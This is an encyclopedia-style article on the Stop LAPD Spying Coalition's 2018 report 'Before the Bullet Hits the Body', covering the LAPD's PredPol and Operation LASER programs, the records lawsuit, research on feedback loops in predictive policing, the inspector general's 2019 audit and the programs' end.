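# "Before the Bullet Hits the Body": the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's 2018 report on predictive policing in Los Angeles

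## The police programs and the fight for their records, 2009 to early 2018

*Before the Bullet Hits the Body* is a report on predictive policing that the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community alliance based in the Skid Row district of Los Angeles, issued in May 2018. Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crime will occur, or who will commit it, and directs officers accordingly. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) had two such programs at the time, PredPol and Operation LASER, and the coalition wanted both abolished. It did not ask for more transparency or oversight, the Community Resource Hub (2018) notes, because it regarded policing itself as violent by design. The report's evidence included internal police records that the coalition had sued to get. The LAPD ended Operation LASER in 2019 and stopped using PredPol in 2020, and the coalition credits the report with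 helping to frame its campaign against them.

The coalition began in the summer of 2011, according to The Intercept's *L.A. Activists Want to Bring Surveillance Conversation Down to Earth* (2016), and its first target was Suspicious Activity Reporting. Under that national program, which dates from 2008, local police could open secret intelligence files on people for harmless behavior such as taking photographs in public. CalArts' *Fall WHAP! Series 'Black Out'*, a notice for a lecture series, also cites a local trigger, the LAPD's Special Order 11, which authorized officers to gather intelligence on non-criminal behavior. Jamie Garcia, who led the coalition's work on predictive policing, told ScheerPost (2018) that this work belonged together with the campaign against Suspicious Activity Reporting. In her view, counterterrorism methods were moving into ordinary policing and bringing a presumption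 of guilt before anything had happened.

### PredPol

PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, is commercial software that marks small squares on a map where it forecasts certain crimes for the next shift. University professors in Los Angeles developed it in close collaboration with the LAPD, which first deployed it in 2011 in Foothill, one of the department's 21 geographic areas. The software uses the type, place and time of each past crime, but no information about particular people.

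The method comes from the study of earthquakes. A quake raises the chance of further shocks nearby for a while, and a burglary or car theft seems to do something similar for its block. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, set out the version that they tested in three LAPD areas, with an LAPD co-author, Sean Malinowski. They divided each area into square boxes and gave every box *n* a crime rate at time *t*:

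$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_n^i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_n^i)}$$

The left-hand side, $\lambda_n(t)$, is the predicted rate of crime in box $n$ at time $t$. The first term on the right, $\mu_n$, is a constant background rate, which is high in boxes that had many crimes in the past 365 days. The sum runs over all earlier crimes in the box, and $t - t_n^i$ is the time since crime *i*. The parameter $\theta$ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly triggers. If it is below 1, every chain of triggered crimes eventually ends. A larger $\omega$ makes the rate jump more sharply right after a crime and return to the background rate sooner. Statisticians call this kind of process self-exciting.

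Suppose, using invented numbers, that a box has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, $\theta$ is 0.2 and $\omega$ is 0.1 per day. A car theft yesterday adds 0.2 × 0.1 × $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.018, to today's rate. A theft thirty days ago adds about 0.001. Today's rate is then about 0.029, nearly three times the background, and almost all of the increase comes from yesterday's theft.

The software has to estimate the parameters because nobody observes which crimes are aftershocks. It starts from a guess, computes the probability that each crime set off each later one, uses those probabilities to improve the guess, and repeats the process until the estimates stabilize. During the trial, it did this at 4 a.m. each day and then ranked the boxes. The top twenty for each area and shift went onto a map, and officers received a printout at roll call. They were told to "get in the box" when they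 had time and could decide what to do there.

Accounts of the size of a box differ. Mohler and colleagues used squares 150 meters (roughly 500 feet) on each side, or 22,500 square meters, to match a city block in Foothill. The Intercept (2018) wrote of "150 square-meter areas." The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) gives "a 500 square foot area," which is about the size of a small apartment. Both seem to have turned the length of a side into an area.

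The Los Angeles trial covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. By 2019 the department used PredPol only for motor vehicle theft and burglary or theft from a vehicle. The inspector general also described the software as analyzing ten years of crime data, whereas the trial used 365 days. In both cases, the model used only recorded incidents. It therefore forecasts where police will learn of crime, which *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) distinguishes from where crime will happen. Crimes that patrols discover are then added to the data.

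### Operation LASER

Operation LASER, short for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration, dealt with gun violence and targeted people as well as places. Its money came from the Smart Policing Initiative, through which the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance funded ten police agencies to try data-based strategies. Each agency had to take on a research partner, and the LAPD's was Justice & Security Strategies, a consulting firm headed by Craig Uchida. The inspector general lists two grants, $499,959 in 2009 and $400,000 in 2014. Architecture of Surveillance, the coalition's later online guide, dates the whole sum to 2009. Of the roughly $900,000 the department had spent by September 2018, about $413,000 went to Uchida's firm, more than to police salaries, benefits and equipment combined.

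Uchida and his co-authors explained the name in the Smart Policing Initiative's *Reducing Gun-Related Violence through Operation LASER* (2012) by comparing the program to laser surgery, in which a doctor "uses modern technology to remove tumors or improve eyesight." Police would diagnose an area, identify its offenders and extract them with little harm to the people around them. The extraction would be "non-invasive," meaning that police would not use task forces or saturation patrols. The medical vocabulary carried over into daily use, with people on the program's lists called "chronic" offenders and the time police spent in a targeted area called its "dosage."

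The research phase began in 2009, and the program started in September 2011 in Newton, a police area of nine square miles and about 150,000 people in South Los Angeles. Newton had the third-highest number of gun crimes in the city that year, the department counted 44 active gangs there, and its newly promoted captain was open to using data. The department added three more areas in 2015 (77th Street, Southwest and Southeast) and four in each of the next three years, bringing the total to 16 of the city's 21 areas. Deputy Chief Dennis Kato told The Intercept in May 2018 that the whole city would be using the program by early 2019.

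### From a street stop to a list of twelve

The Chronic Offender Program was the part of Operation LASER that dealt with individuals. Officers recorded street stops on field interview cards, whether or not they made an arrest. The cards went to the area's Crime Intelligence Detail, which in Newton at first consisted of two officers and one analyst. They read each day's cards, arrest reports and crime reports for signs of violence or guns, and picked out people who seemed worth a closer look. This first selection was based on the analyst's judgment rather than a score.

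For the closer look, called a "work-up," the analyst used software from Palantir, a data-mining company, to search many databases from one place: national and state criminal histories, county statistics, and the LAPD's own crime, arrest and field interview files. The Intercept also lists license plate readers and social media networks. The department had used Palantir since September 2011 and said that a bulletin that once took an hour to compile now took about five minutes. The time saved mattered because officers were stopping so many people. According to The Appeal's *The LAPD Has a New Surveillance Formula, Powered by Palantir*, Uchida recalled that officers in the program's first area had been stopping around 100 people a day, more than analysts could process. The software did not choose the names, however. Analysts applied the points, and a Palantir spokesperson told The Appeal that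 selection and vetting were "a human-driven process."

The point system had two versions. The original gave 5 points for each of four facts about a person and 1 point for every "quality police contact" in the last two years. In 2017 the department changed two of the five rules so that every violent-crime arrest and every gun incident earned points. The table shows how an invented man would score under both versions. Police list him as a gang member, and he is on parole. He has three quality contacts and two recent arrests for violent crime, one involving a handgun.

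| Original rule | His points | 2017 rule | His points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gang member: 5 | 5 | Unchanged | 5 |
| On parole or probation: 5 | 5 | Unchanged | 5 |
| Any prior arrest with a handgun: 5 | 5 | Each incident involving a gun in the last two years: 5 | 5 |
| Any violent crime on the record: 5 | 5 | Each violent-crime arrest in the last two years: 5 | 10 |
| Each quality contact in the last two years: 1 | 3 | Unchanged | 3 |
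| **Total** | **23** | **Total** | **28** |

His second violent-crime arrest accounts for the whole difference. Under the 2017 rules, the handgun arrest alone adds 10 points because it counts once as violence and once as a gun incident. The Appeal called the new criteria broader, which is true for someone with several recent arrests but not for someone with only old ones. A single handgun arrest from ten years earlier added 5 points under the original rules but none under the new ones.

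Police contacts could add more to a person's score than their value of one point each suggests. The four fixed criteria of the original system could yield at most 20 points, yet the Smart Policing Initiative reported in 2012 that Newton's top scorer had 31 and that everyone in the top ten had more than 25. The top scorer must therefore have had at least 11 quality contacts in two years, and the others at least 6 each. But none of the documents the department gave the inspector general defined a "quality" contact. Staff said they meant field interview cards whose narrative showed that a gun was involved in the underlying incident. The Appeal, which assumed that every stop counted, described a man whom officers had stopped twice a day on four days within six weeks. Those stops would have added at least 8 points if The Appeal was right, but possibly none under the staff's definition.

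Analysts ranked people by their totals and put the 12 highest scorers in each area on its list. From 2017, each list also included five to ten back-ups. Every area had to list at least 12 people, even if it was relatively quiet. A Chronic Offender Bulletin for each person showed their booking photograph, address, date of birth, arrest history, gang affiliation, vehicles and most recent police contacts. Officers saw the bulletins at roll call and on their patrol-car computers. The template included a warning, which the City Attorney's office had approved in 2011, that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone could not justify a detention or an arrest.

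The area's commanding officer then approved the list and assigned each person to a unit, which reported back every two weeks. The department recommended sending a letter, checking for outstanding warrants and compliance with parole or probation, and knocking on the person's door to describe services that might help them stay out of trouble. Its written guidance also allowed officers who saw listed people to "stop them, do a field interview, and let them go." Such a stop produced a new field interview card and perhaps another point. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist who did field research with the LAPD in 2015, told The Appeal that officers knew the bulletins gave them no probable cause. The idea was to talk to the person and perhaps catch them doing something.

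When people on the list went into custody, they were removed and replaced by back-ups. By August 2012 police had arrested 87 of the 124 people for whom Newton had made bulletins in the first year. Those who stayed free could get off the list by avoiding the police, for two years by Brayne's account. "If they don't get stopped, they stop being on the list," Kato told The Intercept, adding that he did not think the system was ideal. The department did not notify people when it removed them. The letter appears to have been optional, so whether people ever learned that they had been on the list could depend on where they lived.

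### LASER Zones and Anchor Points

The place-based half of the program also relied more on human choices than PredPol did. In Newton, the team mapped six years of gun crimes, arrests and calls for service and chose five hotspots, four of them business corridors along major avenues. As the program spread, analysts routinely plotted violent and gun-related crime on a map shaded from white, for an isolated incident, to scarlet, for a large cluster. The analyst then drew a box over the densest part, preferring busy commercial areas. The box became a LASER Zone once the commanding officer accepted it or changed its size. An LAPD document quoted by The Intercept suggests that analysts also considered what people in a neighborhood were doing, such as dealing drugs on a corner or playing chess in the park.

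A zone stayed in place for at least nine months, whereas PredPol's boxes could move every shift. Senior officers or detectives chose Anchor Points, specific places in the zone that they linked to its crimes. They had no formula and relied on their field experience. Department materials suggested remedies beyond patrol, including eviction, conditions on a business's license and changes to the physical surroundings. Patrol officers were to spend their free time on shift in the zone at the hours when its crimes tended to occur. A locating device in most cars automatically logged the time spent there, known as dosage, and a Palantir dashboard showed it beside the crime figures.

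### The records request and the lawsuit

Some of this was public before the coalition requested records, including the original point system, which the Smart Policing Initiative had published in 2012. The current version and its supporting records were not public. On May 10, 2017, Hamid Khan, one of the coalition's founders, sent the LAPD a request under the California Public Records Act for nine sets of records. He asked for the grant applications, evaluations and internal reports, and for the names of the divisions using the program and any programs that worked alongside it. He also asked for the criteria for choosing chronic offenders, the data elements (such as race and age) that went into a bulletin, the databases that Palantir searched, and every Chronic Offender Bulletin since the program began.

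The law gives an agency ten days to decide whether it holds records it must disclose, and up to fourteen more in unusual circumstances. The LAPD first answered on June 6, almost four weeks after the request, to say that it needed the fourteen-day extension. The extension ran out too, and Khan wrote again on July 17. Four days later the department emailed him twice within twenty minutes, first to say that it would check on progress and then to promise the records by July 29, but no records came.

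The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition sued for the records with a *Verified CPRA Petition* dated February 13, 2018, although The Appeal places the suit in March. The petition asked a judge to order a diligent search and the release of the records, declare that the LAPD had broken the law, and award attorneys' fees. According to the petition, the coalition and the Los Angeles chapter of the National Lawyers Guild had made two requests in 2015, and the department produced the documents only after they filed an earlier petition.

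The second suit also succeeded, at least in part. By early May the coalition had a two-page LAPD checklist on chronic offenders, which contained the revised point system, the minimum of 12 bulletins and the instruction to have back-ups ready. The checklist was dated October 2017, five months after the coalition's request, so a timely answer would presumably have included only the older rules. The coalition also obtained a slide presentation with instructions for officers to ask how many chronic offenders they had arrested in the previous two weeks, and a 2017 request to extend the federal grant, which described plans to expand the program to more divisions. It gave the documents first to The Appeal, which published its account on the day the coalition released its own report. Khan told The Intercept that same week that the coalition was still waiting for other records, including those on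 the program's funding and data sources.

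## What the report argued and the evidence it gave, May 2018

The coalition released *Before the Bullet Hits the Body* outside police headquarters on May 8, 2018. Members then took their demands into that day's Police Commission meeting, where police arrested two of them, Courthouse News reported. The title presumably refers to what happens to people before a police shooting. Jamie Garcia told The Appeal that constant surveillance and harassment raise the chance of an encounter going wrong, and "the next thing you know, you're a chalk outline."

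Courtney Echols, a graduate student in criminology at the University of California, Irvine, wrote at least two parts of the report. Echols had been active in the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition since 2016. Echols's curriculum vitae (2025) lists the parts as "LASER's Racist Feedback Loop" and "Crime Data: A Biased and Racist Social Construct." These titles summarize the report's main argument, that police records reflect whom officers choose to stop and that a program built on those records sends officers back to the same people. The coalition's own description of the report also mentions the creation of an "other," the "deep complicity of academia," corporate profit, and the trauma that the programs caused.

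### The reply to Upturn

The coalition had made most of this argument 17 months earlier. In 2016 Upturn, an advocacy organization in Washington, published "Stuck in a Pattern," a survey of predictive policing systems that recommended ways to reform them. The coalition responded that December with an open letter, *Predictive Policing* (2016), and accused Upturn of recommending reforms before investigating where crime data came from. The coalition wrote that police stop and arrest Black and Latino people disproportionately, so these groups appear more often in the records, and software that learns from the records creates "a feedback loop of injustice."

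Upturn had suggested that police could get a fuller picture of crime from public health data and surveys of victims. The coalition objected that this would give police information that some victims had deliberately kept from them. It also wanted an investigation of who profited. PredPol's founders included professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Santa Clara University, and Rutgers professors had invented a competing method, Risk Terrain Modeling. In the letter, the coalition also criticized the underlying criminology. Rational choice theory, for example, treats an offender as someone weighing risks against rewards, and the coalition thought this left out the social and legal conditions that lead to crime.

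The coalition also complained that Upturn had consulted police departments but hardly any residents. It called for focus groups, surveys and first-hand stories, which its own report then supplied. The letter discussed PredPol but never mentioned Operation LASER, so the 2018 report's attention to a scored list of individuals was new, as was its use of police documents.

### Tumors, suspicion and professors

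The coalition made Operation LASER's medical vocabulary, from "tumors" to "chronic" offenders, one of its main targets. According to The Intercept, it accused both programs of "pathologizing" people and entire neighborhoods, and of continuing racist policing "under the apparent neutrality of objective data." Garcia argued in Truthdig's *The Disastrous 'War on Terror' Has Come Home* that when police treat a person or a place as the disease, they overlook poverty, racism and bad schools as causes. She also saw little new in the approach, since an earlier program called Weed and Seed had promised to pull out the weeds and plant something better.

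The coalition also argued that predictive policing made stops and searches easier to justify. Officers in the United States need "reasonable suspicion," meaning specific facts that point to criminal activity, before detaining someone, and the coalition called the effect of predictive policing "a dangerous perversion and weaponization" of that standard. No released document changed the legal rule, and the bulletins carried a warning that they could not justify a detention. The claim is better understood as being about practice, because an officer who has a bulletin in the car or is standing in a forecast box may read ordinary behavior as suspicious. Testing this would require comparing stops inside and outside the boxes, or stops of listed and unlisted people, and the coalition had no such data.

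The charge against universities had firmer support, because some of PredPol's academic founders had written up its field trial with an LAPD co-author. The coalition also traced the software to counterinsurgency work in Iraq and Afghanistan. Garcia's evidence in the interview was a slide by Jeff Brantingham, one of PredPol's creators, that placed a picture of Afghan men beside one of Latino youths. The slide suggests that Brantingham saw insurgency and crime as similar problems, but it does not establish Courthouse News's claim that the military developed PredPol.

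### Documents, a survey and focus groups

The released police documents were the strongest evidence for how the department meant the Chronic Offender Program to work. They described listed people as "not suspects but persons of interest," a phrase with no defined legal meaning. Information from the bulletins went into an internal database for "tracking and monitoring." Analysts had to check every week whether each person was still active or in custody, and special units had to report their progress at weekly crime control meetings. Garcia feared that these requirements would push officers into unfounded arrests. Sarah Brayne told The Appeal that during her fieldwork officers had more high scorers than they could deal with, which makes that pressure less likely. The documents are instructions, so they don't show how often officers followed them.

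The survey had about 300 respondents of different races, ages and genders, from different areas. The Intercept reported that 76 percent said police never stopped them, while 2 percent reported being stopped "between 11 and 30 times a week or more." It did not report how the coalition recruited respondents, which matters a great deal because the 2 percent figure represents only about six people. If volunteers handed out forms at coalition meetings, for instance, the survey would probably have overrepresented people in conflict with the police.

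The time unit is also doubtful. Two percent of Los Angeles's roughly 4 million residents is 80,000 people. If each were stopped eleven times a week, that would be about 46 million stops a year. The LAPD recorded 484,000 pedestrian stops over two years, or 242,000 a year, according to data cited by Courthouse News. Including stops of drivers would raise that figure, but nowhere near 46 million. If the question was about stops per year, the same answers would imply at least 880,000 stops, which is much closer to what a department of this size could carry out. Either the unit is wrong, or the six respondents were very unusual, or they counted encounters that police do not record as stops. The survey is consistent with the general idea that police direct most of their attention at a few people, but it cannot measure what share of residents those people make up.

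Residents in the focus groups described what heavy policing felt like. One said that being asked how often they saw police was like being asked "how many times do I see a bird in the day." Another thought that officers knew people before stopping them: "They already know your name and who you are hanging out with." Officers could have learned this by studying bulletins at roll call or by patrolling the same blocks for years. The participants could not have known which, because the department did not reliably tell people that they were on a list.

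The same LAPD data are relevant to the claim that police records are racially skewed. Between July 2012 and June 2014, Black people made up 33 percent of the pedestrians stopped but 9 percent of the city's population. For white people the shares were 17 and 30 percent. Relative to population, police stopped Black residents about six and a half times as often as white residents. Latino residents' share of stops, 46 percent, was close to their share of the population. Operation LASER covered only Newton in those two years, so the figures are of little use for judging the program's effects, but they do describe the policing that produced its data.

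### The loop for people

Suppose two men live in the same police area and appear on its ranked list. Police list both as gang members, both are on probation, and each has one arrest in the last two years for a violent crime without a gun, so each has 15 points under the 2017 rules. The first man lives on a corner where officers constantly stop people, and his six "quality" contacts bring his score to 21. The second lives on a quiet block and has one contact, which brings his score to 16. If the twelfth-highest score in the area is 19, only the first man gets a bulletin.

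Officers now know his face and address. If they stop him four more times, he reaches 25 points, and the gap between the two men grows from five points to nine, although neither has done anything new. A focus group participant made much the same argument about Crenshaw, a largely Black district, saying that if police search only Black people there, they will find something only on Black people.

LAPD staff maintained that only gun-related stops earned a point. If so, the loop would have been weaker, because four routine stops would have added nothing. But some of the men's first 15 points also came from earlier police decisions. At the report's release, Gloria Gonzalez of the Youth Justice Coalition pointed to arrests under gang injunctions, court orders that restrict what alleged gang members may do. That March, a federal judge had barred Los Angeles from enforcing nearly all of its remaining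 injunctions because the people subject to them had not had a chance to contest them in court.

### The loop for places

Two districts might have equal amounts of crime, but because of past records, police send 60 patrols a week to District A and 40 to District B. If half the patrols in each district discover a crime, the week's records will show 30 crimes in A and 20 in B. A program that allocates patrols by recorded crime will then send 60 percent of them to A again, and will keep doing so each week, although the correct split is 50:50.

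Danielle Ensign and colleagues modeled this process in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* with an urn of colored balls. Each day someone draws a ball to decide where an officer goes, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that color goes in. When crime rates are equal and the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, A's long-run share of patrols follows a Beta(60, 40) distribution. The share averages 60 percent rather than moving back toward 50, and it has a 95 percent chance of falling between about 50 and 69 percent.

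Unequal crime rates make the result worse. If an officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in A and an 11 percent chance in B, the urn eventually sends every patrol to B, because each visit to B produces slightly more evidence for returning than a visit to A does.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already tested PredPol's published algorithm on police records in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They chose drug crime in Oakland because they could estimate drug use from a national health survey instead of police data. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. They ran the algorithm on the police records for each day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

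Up to this point the model had only inherited a bias. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would find 20 percent more crime in each targeted square, and fed those extra crimes back into the model. The model then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the squares it had already chosen. The Intercept went too far in 2018 when it wrote that studies had "already shown" the technology to reinforce biased policing. Lum and Isaac had shown only how it could, because they assumed the 20 percent increase and, as The Markup (2021) notes, their study involved no actual PredPol predictions.

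### Crimes that victims report

Defenders of PredPol also replied that the company did not forecast drug crime. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Lum and Isaac did this work, answered in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that their argument applied to any police data that misrepresent where crime occurs. That is true of the inherited bias, but not necessarily of the feedback, whose strength depends on who discovers the crime.

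PredPol's targets in Los Angeles were mostly crimes that victims report. Police usually learn of a stolen car from its owner, who has to report the theft to claim on insurance, and an extra patrol on the street adds few such reports. It may deter thieves, in which case recorded crime falls and the forecast moves elsewhere. A field interview card, by contrast, exists only because an officer filled it in. The feedback loop should therefore have been much stronger in the Chronic Offender Program than in PredPol.

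The urn model shows how much reported crime can help. Ensign and colleagues let $d_A$ and $d_B$ stand for the rates at which patrols discover crime in the two districts and $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the rates at which residents report it. The weights $w_d$ and $w_r$, which add up to 1, determine how much each kind of record counts. A's long-run share of patrols, $x$, then solves

$$\Delta x^2 - (\Delta + R)\,x + w_r r_A = 0,$$

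where $\Delta = w_d(d_B - d_A)$ and $R = w_r(r_A + r_B)$. With rates of 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B for both discovery and reporting, and with equal weights, $x$ is 46.4 percent. The correct share is 47.6 percent. District B, which would have received every patrol without residents' reports, now gets 53.6 percent. The error can be larger when crime rates differ more, and in Ensign and colleagues' simulations PredPol's algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes in the data.

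They also proposed that if police spend 90 percent of their time in one district, the program should discard 90 percent of the crimes that patrols discover there, to cancel the effect of the heavier patrolling. The LAPD's point system had no comparable discount. A quality contact was worth one point regardless of how heavily police patrolled the area.

The correction assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, but they do not. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites a study of US victimization surveys from 1973 to 2005, which found that victims reported only 32 percent of property crimes to the police, and that non-white victims reported less often than white ones. If two districts each have 100 thefts from cars, and victims report 60 in one and 40 in the other, the software gets the same false 60:40 split even without feedback. Just Tech's *Predictive Policing Is Still Racist*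 likewise concludes that training on victims' reports instead of arrests does not appear to remove the bias.

This bias could also run in the opposite direction from the one the coalition described. Where poor or non-white victims report less, the software will underestimate crime in their neighborhoods and send fewer patrols there. Police behavior can also change how much people report. One study in Isaac's review estimated that residents of Milwaukee's minority neighborhoods made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after officers beat a man named Frank Jude. Another found that a 10 percent larger police force was associated with a 1.54 percent higher reporting rate for household thefts. That would also create a feedback loop through victims' reports, but a weak one.

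### Why the coalition rejected reform

The coalition did not see a better formula as the solution. In a 2016 letter, it had written that the problem was "not the data itself" but the racism of law enforcement, and that reforms would only make surveillance look legitimate. It demanded an end to all police surveillance programs, reparations for people whose rights the programs had violated, and the transfer of the programs' funding to housing, schools and health care.

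Garcia based this position on the coalition's experience opposing police drones. She told Truthdig that the coalition had collected 3,000 signatures against the drones and that 99 percent of respondents to the department's own survey opposed them. The Police Commission and the City Council approved them anyway. She argued that an ordinance giving officials more control over surveillance would therefore change little, because the officials trusted the police. Her example is stronger evidence against oversight by those two bodies than against oversight in general, and a rule giving residents a binding vote would have produced a different result.

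But at the release the coalition also asked for disclosure of the hotspots' locations and the number of police shootings in them, a way for people to contest their listing, an independent evaluation, and an audit by the inspector general. It had demanded both disclosure and abolition in 2016. The two demands are compatible if the coalition wanted information to help end the programs, not as a condition for keeping them.

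According to The Markup, PredPol's founders found in Los Angeles data that arrest rates for people of color were about the same whether the software or human analysts had chosen the hotspots. This weakens the claim that PredPol made racial disparities worse. It supports the coalition's view that the software continued what police were already doing, but it also implies that police could drop PredPol and leave the disparities unchanged. Garcia, who did not expect otherwise, called dismantling the two programs a step on "the long road towards abolition," meaning the abolition of policing.

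## Hearings, the audit and the end of the programs, 2018 to 2020

### Press coverage and the department's defense

Early coverage focused on the police documents and Palantir. The Appeal named the company in its headline, and Gizmodo followed with an article about targets "selected by agency data-mining techniques," although analysts, not software, chose the names. The Intercept wrote more about the coalition's survey and focus groups.

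The department declined The Appeal's request for an interview, but Deputy Chief Dennis Kato defended the bulletins the next month on National Public Radio, in a story that WOSU also carried as *How Data Analysis Is Driving Policing* (2018). He called the program "disruption of crime" and said officers should watch listed people and stop them if there was a lawful reason. Arrests in Los Angeles had fallen along with crime, which he took to mean that "we're arresting the right people." Citywide totals cannot show that, because the decline had begun a generation earlier and most areas had used Operation LASER for less than three years. Kato also said he would tell anyone who asked at a station whether they were on the list, but few people would have known to ask.

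Sarah Brayne told NPR that when she asked LAPD captains whether they would adopt the program, some said they would not touch it "with a 10-foot pole" and called it a civil liberties nightmare. She did her fieldwork in 2015, so these doubts probably predate the coalition's report.

### The review and an unannounced suspension

The Police Commission held a special meeting on data-driven policing on July 24, 2018. LAPD (2018) announced four presenters: the inspector general, the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California, the department and the coalition. The department defended its tools, but Chief Michel Moore supported an audit of them.

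On August 14 the commission voted unanimously for a review. The coalition had asked for one, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*, and Courthouse News wrote that the vote came "after months of pressure" from advocates. Commissioner Shane Murphy Goldsmith, who introduced the motion, wanted to know how the programs had affected communities of color. Courthouse News listed Suspicious Activity Reporting, the coalition's oldest target, among the programs under review. The inspector general's list instead has ELUCD, a company that surveys residents through phone ads, so the audit did not cover Suspicious Activity Reporting.

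Commissioner Cynthia McClain-Hill won a separate vote to review and modify the Chronic Offender Bulletins, and said she was "of the mind that they should be discontinued." That month the department suspended the Chronic Offender Program, saying it wanted to revise it in response to concerns from the inspector general and others. The department did not tell the public, and Jamie Garcia told MuckRock that she learned of the suspension only when the audit came out seven months later.

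### The audit and the report compared

Inspector General Mark Smith's report is dated March 12, 2019, the day the commission discussed it. His staff visited eight police areas, examined a database of 637 listed people and analyzed the movements of patrol cars. They interviewed police personnel, but their description of their methods doesn't mention interviewing anyone on the lists.

The coalition had described a formula that made biased policing look objective. The inspector general found that in much of the city, this formula had little to do with who was listed. Of the 637 people listed, 112 had zero points. Five of the eight areas took names from officers' informal referrals. Two areas did not use the point system at all, and three calculated the points afterward to fill in the database. Three areas listed people whose only arrests were for property crimes. These findings support Garcia's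 remark to NPR that the programs put a scientific "veneer" on old practices, but fit less well with the idea that the scores themselves drove the targeting.

Only 255 of the listed people, whom the department had presented as its most active violent offenders, had scores broken down by category. Of those 255, 44 percent had one violent-crime arrest or none, and about half had no gun arrest. The inspector general's staff calculated the number of arrests by dividing points by five. Some of these people may have had older violent records, because the 2017 rules counted only the last two years, but they were hardly the most active offenders at the time.

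The same breakdown suggests that the feedback loop had little effect on most scores. Slightly more than half of the 255 people had fewer than five points from "quality" police contacts, while a single violent-crime arrest added five. A few had between 20 and 45 points from contacts, the equivalent of four to nine such arrests. Repeated stops could have put those few on the list and kept them there.

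The audit supplied evidence the coalition had lacked for its claim that predictive policing weakened the standard of reasonable suspicion, though this evidence does not show how many unlawful stops took place. Only nine of the 16 areas that submitted bulletins used the approved format, which included a warning that a bulletin could not justify a detention. One area's bulletins included instructions to stop the person or, in later versions, to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so." Under the department's written guidance, stops should be constitutional and legal "in many situations," which the inspector general wanted changed to all situations.

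The audit gave less support to the idea that people in the database were constantly harassed. Almost 30 percent of them had no recorded updates, and another 18 percent had just one. Officers failed to find the person they were looking for about 70 percent of the time. Even for the 14 people with the most entries, the inspector general could tie only 12 face-to-face contacts to the program. He also found one complaint and one lower-level use of force that appeared connected to it.

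But the database dated only from 2017, and the department had not transferred all of its earlier records. About a third of the 2,250 entries described arrests and another 14 percent described stops. In most of these cases, the inspector general could not tell whether the program had caused the arrest or stop. The single complaint is also weak evidence, because people who do not know they are on a list cannot complain about it, and four of the eight areas he visited sent no letters.

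### The racial makeup of the list

Of the 233 people on the active list, 53 percent were Latino and 31 percent Black. The inspector general compared these shares with those for the 82,808 arrests for homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault between 2012 and 2018, of which 49 percent were of Latino people and 34 percent of Black people. Together the two groups made up 84 percent of the list and 83 percent of the arrests. CBS News' *LAPD not giving up on data-driven policing* pointed out that he did not call this overrepresentation. But Black people made up 9 percent of the city's population, so their share of the list was more than three times their share of the population.

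Comparing the list with arrests cannot settle whether the list was biased, because the coalition complained about arrests too. If police arrest Black people too readily, a list that matches the arrests has the same bias. The benchmark still has some value, since arrests for violent crime often follow a victim's report and leave officers less discretion than drug arrests do. But it also has a statistical problem, because every area was supposed to list at least 12 people regardless of how much violence it had.

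In a hypothetical city with two areas, one area has 900 violent-crime arrests, half of them of Black people, and the other has 100, a tenth of them of Black people. Black people account for 46 percent of the city's arrests. If each area lists twelve people in the same racial proportions as its own arrests, the combined list will be only 30 percent Black. A combined list that was 46 percent Black would match the citywide arrests but overrepresent Black people in at least one area, relative to that area's arrests. A better test would compare each area's list with victims' descriptions of offenders in that area, but the inspector general did not attempt one.

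### Boxes, shops and encampments

PredPol appeared to affect residents much less than the Chronic Offender Program. In January 2019 patrol cars made 24,247 visits to 1,359 PredPol boxes, and about 74 percent of the visits lasted less than a minute. Many were probably officers driving past. A third of the boxes had three visits or fewer all month. The two locations where officers spent the most time both contained police facilities. Short visits do not rule out harm, because a stop that begins in a box may continue elsewhere. But these records do not suggest that PredPol put large numbers of police in neighborhoods.

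The inspector general reviewed 766 recorded activities, most of which were patrols. Evictions, one of the remedies suggested for Anchor Points, generally did not appear among them. He concluded that the data raised no concern about police targeting residences. However, his appendix lists an apartment, a homeless shelter and two homeless encampments among the Anchor Points, and four of the activities were "transient enforcement." Evictions by landlords would also not necessarily have appeared in the police database.

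Garcia mainly criticized the audit for ignoring the activists who had asked for it and the effect on human and civil rights. The coalition's written response called on the LAPD to stop trying to "reform" harmful programs. Smith had recommended reforms, including written rules for selection, a way to appeal, no minimum number of names and independent evaluations.

### Whether the programs reduced crime

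The studies that the department could cite for Operation LASER came from its paid research partner, Craig Uchida's firm, which had helped create the program. In the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *The Los Angeles Smart Policing Initiative*, his team analyzed monthly crime from January 2006 to June 2012 to see whether the trend in Newton changed when the program began. They estimated 5.4 fewer violent crimes a month. The change in gun crime was not statistically significant, although the program was meant to reduce gun violence. The team thought that ten months of data might have been too few. They reported that 18 other police areas had not seen the same declines, but in a footnote they mentioned four similar trends and dismissed them as statistical artifacts.

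*Operation LASER and the Effectiveness of Hotspot Patrol* (Uchida and Swatt 2013) compared smaller units, called reporting districts, in Newton with those in seven other police areas. Where police targeted both people and places, gun crime fell by an additional 7.2 percent a month, according to the Evidence-Based Policing Matrix's *Neighborhood* entry on the study. Where they used only the Chronic Offender Program, the Matrix's *Individuals* entry gives a 2 percent reduction that was not statistically significant. The Chronic Offender Program, the most intrusive part of Operation LASER, thus had no demonstrated effect by itself. It may have helped in combination with patrols, but Uchida and Swatt could not test this, because the program's list covered all of Newton and no district had patrols without it.

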